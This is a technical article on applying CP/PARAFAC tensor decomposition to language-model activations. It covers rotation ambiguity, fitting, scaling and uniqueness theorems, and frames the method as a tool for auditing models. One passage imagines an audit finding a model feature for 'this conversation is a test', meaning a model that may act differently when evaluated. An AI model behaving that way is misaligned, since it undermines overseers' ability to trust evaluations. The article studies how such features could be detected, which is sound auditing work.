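# Tensor decomposition of neural network activations: uniqueness, rank selection and use in model auditing

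## Activations as a multi-way array, and why matrix factors are ambiguous

Tensor decomposition methods break an array of numbers with three or more axes into a small set of simpler patterns. Psychologists developed the main methods between the 1940s and 1970, and chemists adopted them in the 1980s. Kolda and Bader (2009), in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, list later uses in signal processing, computer vision, data mining and neuroscience. Language models also produce data of this form. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations, which researchers study to learn what the model has represented about the text. Most researchers arrange the activations as a table and factorize that, whereas tensor methods factorize the multi-axis array directly. Tensor methods are still rare in this field. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods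 for Language Models*, found only a handful of recent interpretability papers that make multi-way structure the object of analysis.

Tensor decompositions are worth trying because an array with three or more axes can, under certain conditions, have only one factorization. A matrix has infinitely many that fit it equally well, so an analyst needs an extra assumption to choose one.

### From a prompt to a four-way array

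A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, starts by cutting text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looking up a vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the layers that follow as adding to a running sum at each token position, a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds a result back to it twice. The attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward step then works on each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into a prediction of the next token.

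Because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. What layer 5 writes can therefore appear in the vectors of all later layers. This is the main reason to expect regularities along the layer axis.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of a fairly small example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position. Suppose an analyst runs 1,000 prompts through it, keeps 128 positions from each, and saves the vector after every layer. That makes 1,000 × 128 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 billion, or 34 GB at 16 bits each. Each number has four labels, so x_ptlh is the value for prompt p, token position t, layer l and hidden dimension h (one coordinate of the vector).

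Each of the four axes is a mode. According to Harshman and Lundy's *PARAFAC* (1994), the psychologist Ledyard Tucker coined the term in the 1960s because each axis of a data set can stand for a different "mode of measurement". A slice is the part of the array left after fixing all but two of the labels. For example, fixing the prompt and the layer leaves a matrix of 128 positions by 4,096 hidden dimensions.

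Tan and Meyer (2024), in *The structure is the message*, an introduction for biologists, count an axis as a proper mode only if each of its labels refers to the same thing throughout the data. For example, "Sample 1" of liver cells and "Sample 1" of skin cells belong together only if both came from the same patient. By this rule, layers qualify because layer 10 is the same part of the model for every prompt. Hidden dimensions also qualify because all layers write into one residual stream, so coordinate 7 is the same coordinate at layers 3 and 30. Token positions are doubtful because position 17 can hold a verb in one prompt and a comma in another.

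### Outer products and unfolding

The outer product, the building block of these methods, combines vectors into a larger array by multiplying their entries in every combination. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) describes the outer product of two vectors a and b as a matrix with entries a_i b_j. Three vectors give a three-way array with entries a_i b_j c_k, and so on.

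Tan and Meyer illustrate such a block with an invented data set that records the amounts of three nutrients four people eat at two meals. The people have appetites in the ratio 2, 1, 4, 3, every meal contains the nutrients in the ratio 2, 1, 3, and dinner is twice the size of lunch. All 24 numbers follow from these three short vectors. For example, the first person's dinner contains 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 units of the third nutrient. An array that is a single outer product, like this one, has rank one. Describing real data takes a sum of several such products.

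Unfolding, also called flattening or matricization, rearranges a multi-way array into a matrix. Kolda and Bader illustrate this with a 3 × 4 × 2 array that holds the numbers 1 to 24. The first slice is a 3 × 4 matrix containing 1 to 12, filled in column by column, so its first column is 1, 2, 3. The second slice contains 13 to 24 in the same order. Unfolding along the first mode places the two slices side by side to form a 3 × 8 matrix. Column 5 of this matrix is the first column of the second slice, with entries 13, 14 and 15.

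The matrix keeps every number, and anyone who knows the original sizes can fold it back into the array. But each column used to have two labels, its slice and its position within that slice, and now has only one. Columns 1 and 5 had the same position in different slices, columns 1 and 2 came from the same slice, and columns 1 and 6 shared neither label. A standard matrix method treats all three pairs alike. If the eight columns are shuffled, it returns the same factors with their entries shuffled to match, so it doesn't use the original arrangement.

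Tan and Meyer illustrate the loss with a drug experiment. Once the columns are labelled "drug A, 1 hour" and "drug A, 3 hours", they are analyzed as unrelated conditions, although they share a drug. The same happens with activations on a larger scale. Unfolding the Llama array with the hidden dimensions as columns gives 4,096,000 rows, one for each combination of prompt, position and layer. A factor of this matrix has a separate weight for every row, and nothing connects its weight at prompt 5, position 40, layer 10 with its weight at the same prompt and position in layer 11, or with its weights in layer 10 of another prompt. Researchers often reduce the problem by analyzing one layer at a time, which leaves 128,000 rows but removes the comparison between layers.

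The multi-way form records which numbers share an index, such as layer 10, but not the order of the indices. It does not record that layer 10 comes just before layer 11, so renumbering the layers would not change the result.

### Rotation ambiguity

Matrix methods have a further problem, which is older than neural networks. Take a matrix X with one row per prompt and one column per hidden dimension, and factorize it as X = AB′. The rows of B′ are directions in the space of activations. (The prime marks a transpose, a matrix with rows and columns exchanged.) The rows of A say how much of each direction each prompt contains. Now choose any invertible matrix S of matching size. Since SS⁻¹ is the identity,

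X = AB′ = (AS)(S⁻¹B′).

The factors AS and S⁻¹B′ mix the original factors and reproduce X equally well. This freedom is called rotation ambiguity, though S need not be a geometric rotation.

Two prompts and two hidden dimensions are enough to see it. Let the first prompt have activations (2, 1) and the second (1, 2). Here are three factorizations of the same four numbers:

| Factorization | Directions | Amounts in prompt 1 | Amounts in prompt 2 |
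|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Orthogonal factors | (½, ½) and (½, −½) | 3 and 1 | 3 and −1 |
| One direction per prompt | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

The matrix S with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) turns the raw coordinates into the orthogonal factors, and the inverse of X turns them into the factors with one direction per prompt. Both sets of factors reproduce the data exactly, but the two prompts have equal amounts of a strong common feature in the orthogonal set and share no feature in the other.

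Some choices of S are harmless because they only reorder or rescale the factors. The rest mix the factors, and the number of free parameters grows quickly with the number of factors, R. S has R² entries, R of which account for rescaling, so R² − R free parameters remain, or 2,450 for 50 factors. Improving the fit does not remove this ambiguity. A well-known theorem, which Taylor reviews, identifies the closest approximation to X of any given rank, but it determines only the product AB′, not S.

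The 4,096 raw coordinates of the residual stream are one arbitrary set of axes among many. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, together with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

### Constraints that pick one answer

To get a single answer out of a matrix, an analyst has to add a requirement that most choices of S would violate.

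Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the factors to be orthogonal (at right angles and uncorrelated) and orders them by how much variance each explains. In the example, PCA gives the orthogonal factors if one skips the usual step of first subtracting column averages. The solution is unique, apart from signs and ties in explained variance, because the analyst requires orthogonality, but there is no general reason to expect the processes inside a network to be uncorrelated. Harshman and Lundy call such restrictions "mathematically convenient but empirically implausible, or, at best, arbitrary".

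Non-negative matrix factorization forbids negative entries in A and B′, so factors can add but not cancel. This rules out the orthogonal factors above, which have negative entries, but the other two rows of the table both remain possible because they have none. The method also does not work directly on a residual stream, which has both positive and negative values.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that relies on sparsity. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, weighted by the non-zero numbers. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active latents small, either by penalizing the weights or by setting a fixed limit on how many latents may be active. The dictionary usually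 has many more entries than the vector has dimensions, so without sparsity even a fixed dictionary would allow infinitely many ways to write the same vector. In the example, sparsity favours one direction per prompt because each prompt then needs only one latent. This is trivial with as many latents as prompts, but real training sets contain far more vectors than latents. Training also starts from random values, so two runs on the same data may produce different dictionaries.

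Sparsity is similar to a criterion used in psychology. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone proposed choosing factors by "simple structure", which means that each test should depend on as few factors as possible. The motive is similar, although his zeros are in the description of the tests and those of an SAE are in the description of each activation vector. Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC Procedure*, raises an objection to simple structure that also applies to sparsity. If the true influences behind the data do not have the simple form, the criterion will return a distorted version of them. The distortion will be much the same in each study, because the influences and the criterion stay the same. Agreement between studies would therefore be evidence that something real lies behind the factors, but not that the factors represent it accurately.

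Thurstone thought that looking for the one correct set of factors was "an illusory hunt for absolutes". A circle can have many coordinate systems, and one uses whichever is convenient. Harshman accepts this when factors only describe the data, but not when they are supposed to be causes, as in theories of intelligence. The same table of test correlations fits a theory with one general ability plus specific skills and a theory with several correlated abilities. Yet the two theories make different predictions about which abilities would fail together after brain damage or under a drug. The difference between them is therefore real, but the factor model is too weak to detect it.

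### Audits and the extra modes

An audit examines a model for undesirable behaviour or knowledge and produces findings that a second party can check. An auditor might report that the model has an internal feature for "this conversation is a test", that the feature is active in certain prompts, and that suppressing it changes the answers. This is a claim about causes in Harshman's sense. If it rests on a matrix factorization, a second auditor can take the same activations, choose another S, and report a different set of features with exactly the same fit. If both auditors agreed in advance to use PCA, they would get the same factors, but they would still have no reason to think that the model's own processes correspond to those directions.

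The extra modes of the array, such as layers and prompts, might help identify a unique set of factors, as orthogonality, non-negativity or sparsity can for a matrix. This idea comes from the psychologist Raymond Cattell. In *“Parallel Proportional Profiles” and other Principles for Determining the Choice of Factors*, Cattell (1944) compared seven ways of choosing a rotation and argued that the most fundamental was to look at two data sets together. If a factor is a real influence, it should keep its pattern from one data set to the other and only become stronger or weaker as a whole. A mixture of two influences will generally not keep its pattern, because its parts grow or shrink by different proportions.

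Repeating a study is not enough to resolve this ambiguity. In a passage that Harshman quotes, Cattell calls agreement between two similar samples "an empty challenge", because every rotation that fits one will fit the other. The conditions have to change the relative strength of the factors. For a language model, adding layers to the analysis therefore helps only to the extent that features change in strength differently across layers. If all the features grew by the same proportion from layer to layer, 32 layers would be no more informative about the choice of S than one.

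Cattell could not make the principle work in general. His procedure found only uncorrelated factors. When a colleague tried the procedure on hunger and thirst in rats, with food deprivation varying more in one group and water deprivation in the other, Cattell questioned whether the solution meant anything.

Kolda and Bader trace the idea of writing a multi-way array as a sum of outer products to Frank Hitchcock, a mathematician whose 1927 work drew little notice. Tucker brought three-way analysis into psychology in a series of papers in the 1960s, the best known from 1966. His model, now called the Tucker model, is more flexible but leaves the rotation of the factors undetermined. In 1970 Richard Harshman built Cattell's principle into the factor equation by adding a third set of weights for the occasions of measurement. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published the same equation that year,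 having reached it by studying individual differences in how people judge similarity. Harshman tried his version on recordings of 11 people saying 8 vowels, with four frequencies measured for each. He extracted three factors from those 352 numbers without a rotation step, and they matched what phoneticians already knew about vowel quality.

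## The CP decomposition: one profile per mode for each component

The equation that appeared twice in 1970 has several names. Harshman called it PARAFAC, for "parallel factors", and Carroll and Chang called it CANDECOMP, for "canonical decomposition". The abbreviation CP covers both, and many authors now read it as "canonical polyadic". For an array with three modes, the equation is

x_ijk ≈ a_i1 b_j1 c_k1 + a_i2 b_j2 c_k2 + … + a_iR b_jR c_kR.

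Each term on the right is a component. It is the outer product of three vectors, one per mode, and these vectors are the component's profiles. The analyst chooses R, the number of components. Activations have four modes, which adds a fourth profile:

x_ptlh ≈ Σ_r a_pr b_tr c_lr d_hr,

where the sum runs from r = 1 to R. Component r now has a prompt profile a, a position profile b, a layer profile c and a hidden profile d. The profiles belong together, as Ballard and Kolda (2025), in *Tensor Decompositions for Data Science*, point out. The third layer profile combines only with the third prompt, position and hidden profiles, never with the fourth. Unlike the factors of PCA, the profiles within a mode do not have to be orthogonal.

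The CP rank of an array is the smallest number of components, R, that reproduces it exactly. Real data contain noise, so analysts normally use fewer components and accept an approximation.

### Reading a component

Suppose an analyst fits the Llama array and looks at component 7. Its prompt profile has large values for 60 of the 1,000 prompts, all of them in French, and values near zero for the rest. Its position profile starts near zero, rises over the first 20 tokens and then stays level. Its layer profile is close to zero up to layer 4, peaks at layer 12 and fades after layer 28. Its hidden profile is a list of 4,096 numbers that give a direction in the residual stream. Together, the four profiles describe a direction that appears in French prompts, mostly in the middle layers, and reaches full strength after about 20 tokens.

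The profiles also give the exact amount of the direction in each activation vector. If prompt 5 has weight 2.0, position 40 has weight 0.9 and layer 12 has weight 1.5, then the activation vector there contains 2.0 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.7 times the direction. At layer 24, which has weight 0.5, the same prompt and position contain 0.9 times the direction. The 4,096 numbers of the hidden profile mean little by themselves. The analyst chooses the label "French" by looking at which prompts have high weights, so the label is an interpretation and not part of the fit.

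Only the relative sizes within a profile are meaningful. Multiplying a prompt profile by 4 and halving the position and layer profiles leaves the product unchanged. Flipping the signs of two profiles also leaves it unchanged, so a negative entry in the layer profile can't be interpreted until the analyst has checked the signs of the other three profiles. Most software scales every profile to length 1 and stores the overall scale as a single weight per component. The order of the components is also arbitrary.

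### The same direction at every layer

For a fixed prompt, position and layer, the formula describes the activation vector as a sum of R hidden directions, with direction r scaled by a_pr b_tr c_lr. The layer affects only this scale factor, so a CP component keeps the same hidden direction in every layer and only becomes stronger or weaker.

The residual stream partly supports this assumption. If layer 5 writes a direction and layer 20 erases it, one component can represent this with a layer profile that is flat from layer 5 to layer 19 and zero elsewhere.

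One component cannot describe a layer that reads information along one direction and writes it back along another. Suppose a model represents "this text is French" along a direction u up to layer 16 and along a different direction v afterwards. CP then needs two components, and an analyst may report two features where the model has one that moved. The two components would have identical prompt and position profiles. All that separates them is a table of layers by hidden dimensions, so the usual rotation ambiguity applies to u and v. Harshman and Lundy give the general rule: when factors do not vary distinctly in one of three modes, the analysis recovers the space they span but not the individual axes. (Kruskal's condition makes "distinctly" precise.)

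The assumption also applies to the other pairs of modes. The layer profile has to be the same for all prompts, so one component can't represent a feature that peaks at layer 10 in easy prompts and at layer 20 in hard ones. CP requires what Harshman and Lundy call "system variation", in which a factor rises and falls proportionally along all three modes. In "object variation", each object has its own pattern over the third mode. Harshman and Lundy mention a study of personality across the lifespan whose analysts thought it too restrictive to assume that a trait changes over the years in the same proportions for everyone.

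Those analysts fitted the model to covariances instead of the raw scores, which is also possible for activations. For each layer, one computes the covariance of every pair of hidden dimensions across prompts and positions. This gives a 4,096 × 4,096 × 32 array of about 537 million numbers, with no mode for prompts or positions. A feature may then follow a different course through the layers in each prompt, as long as its overall strength differs from layer to layer. However, the basic version of this method assumes that the amounts of different features are uncorrelated, and the hidden directions must still be the same at every layer.

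### Number of parameters

A component has one number for each prompt, each position, each layer and each hidden dimension, for a total of 1,000 + 128 + 32 + 4,096 = 5,256. A fit with 100 components therefore has 525,600 numbers. The Llama array has 16.8 billion entries, about 32,000 for every number in the fit. Of the fitted numbers, 409,600 describe the hidden directions and 3,200 make up the layer profiles.

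With the same 100 directions, a matrix factorization of the unfolded array needs 410 million numbers, 780 times as many as CP, because each of its 4,096,000 rows has its own weights. The matrix factorization will always fit at least as well, because any CP solution is also a possible matrix solution. If CP fits almost as well, the activations have much of the proportional structure that CP assumes.

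A fit with 100 components rebuilds every vector as a combination of the same 100 directions, although the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. A fit of this size can capture broad regularities but not thousands of narrow features. The number of components can go much higher, because the CP rank of an array can exceed the length of its longest mode, whereas the rank of a matrix can't exceed its shorter side.

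### Fitting by alternating least squares

The usual aim is to minimize the sum of squared differences between the data and the fit. This is difficult to do in one go because the unknown profiles multiply each other. But if all modes except one are fixed, the problem becomes ordinary linear regression. Alternating least squares, which both 1970 papers proposed and which is still the standard method, makes use of this. For the Llama array it works as follows:

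1. Choose R, and fill the position, layer and hidden profiles with starting values, usually random numbers.
2. Keep those three sets fixed and solve for the prompt profiles. For each prompt this is a regression with 16.8 million data points (128 × 32 × 4,096) and R unknown weights.
3. Solve for the position profiles in the same way, using the new prompt profiles. Then do the layer profiles and the hidden profiles.
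4. Compute the error and go back to step 2, unless the fit has stopped improving.

Kolda and Bader show that each regression requires inverting only an R × R matrix, here 100 × 100. The computation in each step grows with the number of tensor entries times the number of components.

The fit can be done by hand for the invented diet data from the previous section, in which one component describes four people, three nutrients and two meals. We start with the poor guess that all nutrients and both meals have weight 1. The best weight for each person is then the average of that person's six numbers, which gives 6, 3, 12 and 9. These are in the correct ratio of 2:1:4:3. With the people's weights fixed at these values, regression gives nutrient weights of 1, ½ and 1½, also in the correct ratio. A final regression gives meal weights of ⅔ and 1⅓. The first person's dinner now contains 6 × 1½ × 1⅓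 = 12 units of the third nutrient, which matches the data. One round is enough here because there is only one component and no noise. With several components, each regression uses results from the others that may still be inaccurate, so the procedure can take many rounds.

No step can increase the error, but Kolda and Bader warn that the procedure may not reach the best solution, or even the best one nearby, and that the result can depend heavily on the starting values. The procedure can be set to stop when the error or the profiles barely change, or after a maximum number of rounds. A loose rule can end the run while the profiles are still changing slowly.

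The standard precaution is to repeat the fit from different random starts. Harshman and Lundy recommend six starts and, if all six agree, put the probability below 0.05 that further starts would find another solution at least as easy to reach. If two solutions were equally easy to reach, all six starts would land on the same one only once in 32 times. However, a solution reached by only one start in ten would be missed by all six more than half the time, and it could still have the lower error. The starts also all use the same data set, so analysts add split-half checks on separate parts of the data.

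Harshman and Lundy suggest several reasons why runs from different starting points may disagree. The procedure may have become stuck before reaching the best fit. The analyst may have asked for too few components, so that different runs find different subsets of the components in the data. Or the data may not vary enough to determine the axes, in which case some components may rotate from run to run while the others stay the same.

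The analyst has to fit all CP components together and start again for each value of R. PCA components can be extracted one at a time because the first is the same whether the analyst wants one or ten, but the best single CP component may not appear in the best pair, as Kolda and Bader note. A component labelled "French" in a fit with 50 components may therefore have no exact counterpart in a fit with 51.

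### Centring and scaling

CP has no constant term, and an offset shared by every entry in the data distorts proportional changes. For example, an instrument that reads 10 when it should read 0 records a doubling from 5 to 10 as a rise from 15 to 20. Harshman and Lundy therefore advise removing such offsets before the fit.

The safe way to do this is to subtract averages along one mode at a time. For activations, one could take each combination of position, layer and hidden dimension and subtract its average over the 1,000 prompts. Applying the same operation to the CP formula gives

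x_ptlh − x̄_tlh ≈ Σ_r (a_pr − ā_r) b_tr c_lr d_hr.

The prompt profiles now average to zero, and the other three profiles are unchanged. The components then describe how prompts differ instead of what they all have in common.

Scaling preserves the CP structure if it uses one divisor per slice. For example, dividing everything in layer 10 by the same number only changes the tenth entry of each layer profile, and one can multiply it back afterwards. Giving every column of an unfolded array unit variance, a common step in matrix analysis, generally breaks the structure. If the columns are combinations of layer and hidden dimension, each combination gets its own divisor, and changing the layer and hidden profiles generally can't account for 131,072 separate divisors. Scaling every activation vector to length 1 causes the same problem because each combination of prompt, position and layer gets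 its own divisor.

The activations usually need scaling because squared error gives large values more influence. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activation vectors tend to get longer with depth. If they grew by 5% per layer, the vectors after layer 32 would be about 4.5 times as long as those after layer 1 and would count about 21 times as much in the squared error. The fit would then mostly describe the last layers. Dividing each layer's slice by its typical size prevents this.

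A few very large activations are harder to deal with. An entry 1,000 times the typical size counts as much as a million typical entries, or about 244 whole activation vectors. Using a component to fit that entry can reduce the error more than using it to describe a feature found in many prompts. Dividing by the typical size of the slice does not help much, since the large entry inflates the typical size and the division mainly shrinks everything else. If the large values are all in one place, such as the first token or a few hidden dimensions, the analyst can exclude it.

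Another option is to change the measure of error. Hong, Kolda and Duersch (2018), in *Generalized Canonical Polyadic Tensor Decomposition*, show that squared error corresponds to assuming that every entry has normally distributed noise of the same spread. Their version of CP accepts other measures, including some for counts and yes-or-no data, and the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones.

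### Fluorescence spectroscopy

In chemistry, CP has a physical justification, and chemists can check its results. A fluorescent substance absorbs light at some wavelengths and emits light at longer ones. To measure a sample, an instrument shines light of one wavelength on it (the excitation), records the brightness at many others (the emission), and repeats this for each excitation wavelength. The measurements from several samples form an array of samples × emission × excitation.

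For a dilute sample, the Beer–Lambert law makes the signal of a single substance an outer product. The brightness is proportional to the concentration and to how strongly the substance absorbs the incoming light, while the shape of the emission spectrum stays the same whichever wavelength excited it. Signals from different substances add up. Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues (2013) explain in *Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques. PARAFAC* that each component's sample profile is then proportional to the concentration, its emission profile is an estimate of the emission spectrum, and its excitation profile is proportional to how strongly the substance absorbs light at each wavelength.

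A small data set used by the chemist Rasmus Bro has become a standard demonstration of the CP decomposition. R Documentation's *Amino acids fluorescence data* describes five laboratory samples containing different amounts of three amino acids, tyrosine, tryptophan and phenylalanine. The instrument recorded emission from 250 to 450 nanometres and excitation from 240 to 300, in steps of one nanometre. The resulting 5 × 201 × 61 array holds 61,305 numbers, and a fit with three components has 801. One sample alone would give a 201 × 61 table, and a three-factor fit to a table leaves six free parameters for mixing the factors. The five different mixtures provide the changes in relative strength that Cattell asked for. Bro (1997) wrote in *PARAFAC. Tutorial and applications* that the method can recover pure spectra from data of this kind.

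The approach also works on less clean samples. *Simultaneous determination of aromatic amino acids in different systems using three-way calibration* (2014) describes measurements of the same three amino acids in cell culture and human plasma, despite three interfering substances that the chemists had not identified or calibrated for. The decomposition can give the unknown substances their own components, so they need not distort those of the amino acids. This would be useful in an audit, because nobody has a full list of what a language model represents.

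Even in fluorescence, the proportional structure does not come for free. Murphy and colleagues describe several steps that restore it:

- Some light bounces off the sample without exciting anything and appears at the wavelength it came in with. In the emission × excitation table it forms a diagonal line, which is nothing like an outer product: a thin line across 50 wavelengths would take 50 components to reproduce. Analysts cut it out and treat the gap as missing data, or fill it in from both sides.
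- The sample itself absorbs part of the light on its way in and out. This distorts the emission spectrum by an amount that depends on the excitation wavelength, much as if a feature's hidden direction depended on the layer. Murphy and colleagues cite a survey of 554 Swedish lakes in which more than 97% needed a correction for it at 250 nanometres.
- If some samples are simply diluted versions of others, all concentrations rise and fall together and the components become hard to separate. Dividing each sample by its overall size brings out the differences in composition, and the analyst can reverse the division after the fit.

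Chemists know which corrections to make because they know the physics of the instrument. They can also buy pure tryptophan and compare its spectrum with the component. No law requires activations to be close to proportional, and most features have no pure sample for comparison.

### Tongue shapes

Speech research is closer to work on language models, because the true components are unknown in both. In 1977 Harshman, Peter Ladefoged and Louis Goldstein published an analysis of X-ray images of five speakers pronouncing ten English vowels. They traced the tongue in each image and measured its position along 13 grid lines, which gave 13 × 10 × 5 = 650 numbers.

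Two components, described by 56 numbers in total, reconstructed the data with a correlation above 0.96. In the first, the root of the tongue moves forward while the front moves up. In the second, the tongue moves up and back. The first movement decreases from front vowels to back vowels, and the second decreases from high vowels to low ones. The speakers used the two movements to different degrees, possibly because of differences in their anatomy.

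The model assumes that all speakers make the same two movements and differ only in how much they use each. *Three-index factor analysis models in speech research* expresses this in matrix terms by keeping the weights that describe the tongue the same for every speaker and changing only a set of speaker weights. If all speaker weights were 1, the method would reduce to PCA, and the rotation ambiguity would return. The differences between speakers therefore make the two movements identifiable.

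A later study, *Three acoustically predictable factors underlying vowel tongue shapes* (Nix and Papcun, 1995), found a different number of components. It tracked the tongues of two men and two women saying ten vowels in seven consonant contexts, and reliably extracted three components that held across speakers. This does not refute the earlier result, because the measurements differed and the surrounding consonants varied. But it shows that a good fit and an anatomically sensible interpretation are not enough to determine the number of components. In the amino-acid data, the chemists knew there were three components because they had prepared the samples themselves.

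### Non-negative and sparse variants

Analysts often add constraints to CP, most commonly that the profiles contain no negative numbers. This suits concentrations and spectra, which cannot be negative. Alternating least squares needs only a small change, which is that each regression must find the best weights that are zero or above.

As in the matrix version, this prevents components from cancelling each other. Without it, a component may have a large value where the data are near zero because another component offsets it. Hong and colleagues make a related point about yes-or-no data, where a single component with mixed signs can raise the probability of a "yes" for some entries and lower it for others, which complicates interpretation.

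The hidden profiles of activations have to allow both signs, but an analyst can constrain the prompt, position and layer profiles to be nonnegative. Each component's direction is then present to some degree or absent, but never reversed. This would suit a feature such as "the text is French". It would suit positive versus negative sentiment less well, because the fit would need two components, one for each end of the scale.

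Sparse CP pushes most entries of a profile to exactly zero, usually through a penalty on the sum of their absolute values. A component with a sparse prompt profile involves few enough prompts for a person to read through, much as an SAE latent is active on few inputs. If the penalty applies only to the prompt profiles, dividing them by 100 and multiplying the hidden profiles by 100 leaves the components unchanged but cuts the penalty by a factor of 100, without making anything sparser. Fixing the length of the other profiles prevents this.

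Favier and de Almeida (2014) observe in *Overview of Constrained PARAFAC Models* that constraints of both kinds generally make a decomposition more unique and can make it easier to interpret. However, some of that uniqueness comes from the analyst's assumption rather than the data, and Harshman's objection to simple structure applies again: a sparse fit may distort widely active features in the same way every time. Comparing fits with and without the constraint gives some indication of how much the result depends on it. If the components barely change, the constraint has mostly made them easier to interpret.

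## When a CP decomposition is unique

A CP decomposition can be unique without non-negativity, sparsity or any other added constraint. Uniqueness depends on how much the components differ from one another in each mode, and mathematicians have proved that several conditions guarantee it.

A decomposition is essentially unique if the only possible changes are to reorder the components or rescale their profiles. Let the columns of A, B and C be the profiles in three modes, and let Ā, B̄ and C̄ hold the profiles of any other decomposition of the same array into R components. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013), in *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of Third-Order Tensors*, require that

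Ā = APΛ₁, B̄ = BPΛ₂, C̄ = CPΛ₃.

The matrix P reorders the columns in the same way in every mode. The diagonal matrices Λ₁, Λ₂ and Λ₃ rescale the columns, but Λ₁Λ₂Λ₃ = I, so each component as a whole stays the same. In a matrix factorization, any invertible S could replace PΛ₁. Uniqueness is defined only among decompositions with the same R, so it does not help an analyst choose R.

### A proof with two layers

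The simplest proof uses eigenvectors. Take two prompts, two hidden dimensions and two layers, and write each layer as a matrix with one column per prompt:

X₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and X₂ = [[2, 3], [0, 3]].

Each inner bracket is a row. In layer 1, the first prompt has the activation vector (1, 0) and the second has (1, 1). In layer 2, they have (2, 0) and (3, 3).

Two components produce these eight numbers. One has the hidden profile (1, 0), occurs only in the first prompt, and doubles from layer 1 to layer 2. The other has the hidden profile (1, 1), occurs only in the second prompt, and triples. An analyst who has only the two matrices can recover all this by computing

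X₂X₁⁻¹ = [[2, 1], [0, 3]].

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix scales without changing its direction, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. This matrix doubles (1, 0) and triples (1, 1), so the two hidden profiles are its eigenvectors and their growth factors, 2 and 3, are its eigenvalues.

This works for a general reason. Let A hold the hidden profiles and B the prompt profiles, and let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with the components' weights in the two layers. Then X₁ = AD₁B′ and X₂ = AD₂B′, so

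X₂X₁⁻¹ = AD₂B′(B′)⁻¹D₁⁻¹A⁻¹ = A(D₂D₁⁻¹)A⁻¹.

The prompt profiles cancel in the product, leaving a matrix whose eigenvectors are the columns of A. Any other decomposition into two components must give the same product, so its hidden profiles must also be eigenvectors of this matrix. If the eigenvalues differ, each has only one eigenvector, up to length and sign, so both decompositions have the same hidden profiles up to those changes. A⁻¹X₁ is then the identity and A⁻¹X₂ is [[2, 0], [0, 3]], and these two matrices give the prompt profiles and the layer weights.

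Now suppose both components double, so the layer weights are 2 and 2 instead of 2 and 3. Then X₂ = 2X₁, and X₂X₁⁻¹ is twice the identity. Every nonzero vector is an eigenvector of that matrix, so the calculation cannot identify the components. Any mixing matrix S that fits layer 1 also fits layer 2, which was Cattell's objection to repeating a study on a similar sample.

Harshman's 1970 report contains an early uniqueness theorem, which Harshman credited to Robert Jennrich. It requires the profiles in each of the three modes to be linearly independent, meaning that no profile is a weighted sum of the others in its mode. Keeping one position per prompt from the Llama array leaves 1,000 prompts × 32 layers × 4,096 hidden dimensions. Jennrich's theorem covers at most 32 components for this smaller array, because 33 layer profiles of length 32 can't be linearly independent.

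In Part I of the same work, Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013) also give Harshman's later version, which needs independence in only two modes, provided no two profiles in the third are proportional. This raises the limit to 1,000 components. The decomposition can still be unique if two components both double between layers 3 and 10, since the analyst can compare weighted sums of layers instead of single layers. As long as no two layer profiles are proportional, some pair of sums gives every component a different ratio.

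### Kruskal's theorem

In 1977 Joseph Kruskal published a uniqueness condition that doesn't require the profiles in any mode to be linearly independent. It uses the k-rank, which is the largest k such that every set of k profiles is linearly independent. The ordinary rank requires only one independent set of that size. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have k-rank 2, because any two of them are independent. If (2, 0) replaces (1, 1), the rank is still 2 but the k-rank falls to 1, because (2, 0) is proportional to (1, 0). One proportional pair lowers the k-rank to 1 however many profiles there are.

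Kruskal proved that a three-way decomposition into R components is essentially unique if

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2.

Under this condition R is also the CP rank, so no decomposition has fewer components. The two-layer example just meets the condition, because its k-ranks sum to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If both components double from one layer to the next, the layer profiles have k-rank 1 and the sum is 5, which is too low to meet the condition. *Making Tensor Decoupling More Robust and Less Parametric* (2026) still describes the condition as the best-known sufficient one.

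Nikos Sidiropoulos and Rasmus Bro extended the theorem to arrays with N modes. Their version requires the k-ranks to add up to at least 2R + N − 1, as Jacobsson (2025) states in *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors*. Each extra mode adds its k-rank to the sum but raises the required total by only 1. A matrix can never meet the condition, because its two k-ranks are at most R each and would have to add up to at least 2R + 1.

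The k-rank of a mode can't exceed the length of the mode or the number of components. In the array of 1,000 prompts × 32 layers × 4,096 hidden dimensions, the prompt and hidden profiles can supply 2R between them for up to 1,000 components, and the layers need to add only 2. With more components, the prompts supply 1,000 and the layers 32, so the condition becomes

1,000 + 32 + R ≥ 2R + 2.

The guarantee ends at R = 1,030. Adding the 128 token positions as a fourth mode raises the limit only to 1,157.

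These limits assume that every k-rank is as large as it can be. Confirming this for a particular fit may be impossible because the number of sets of profiles to check grows very quickly. For example, 100 layer profiles contain about 10²⁶ different sets of 32. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) mention this problem in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*. However, a fit with 100 components rarely needs such a check. If the prompt profiles and the hidden profiles are each linearly independent, which is easy to test, the fit is unique as long as the layer profiles have a k-rank of at least 2. Checking that takes 4,950 pairwise comparisons.

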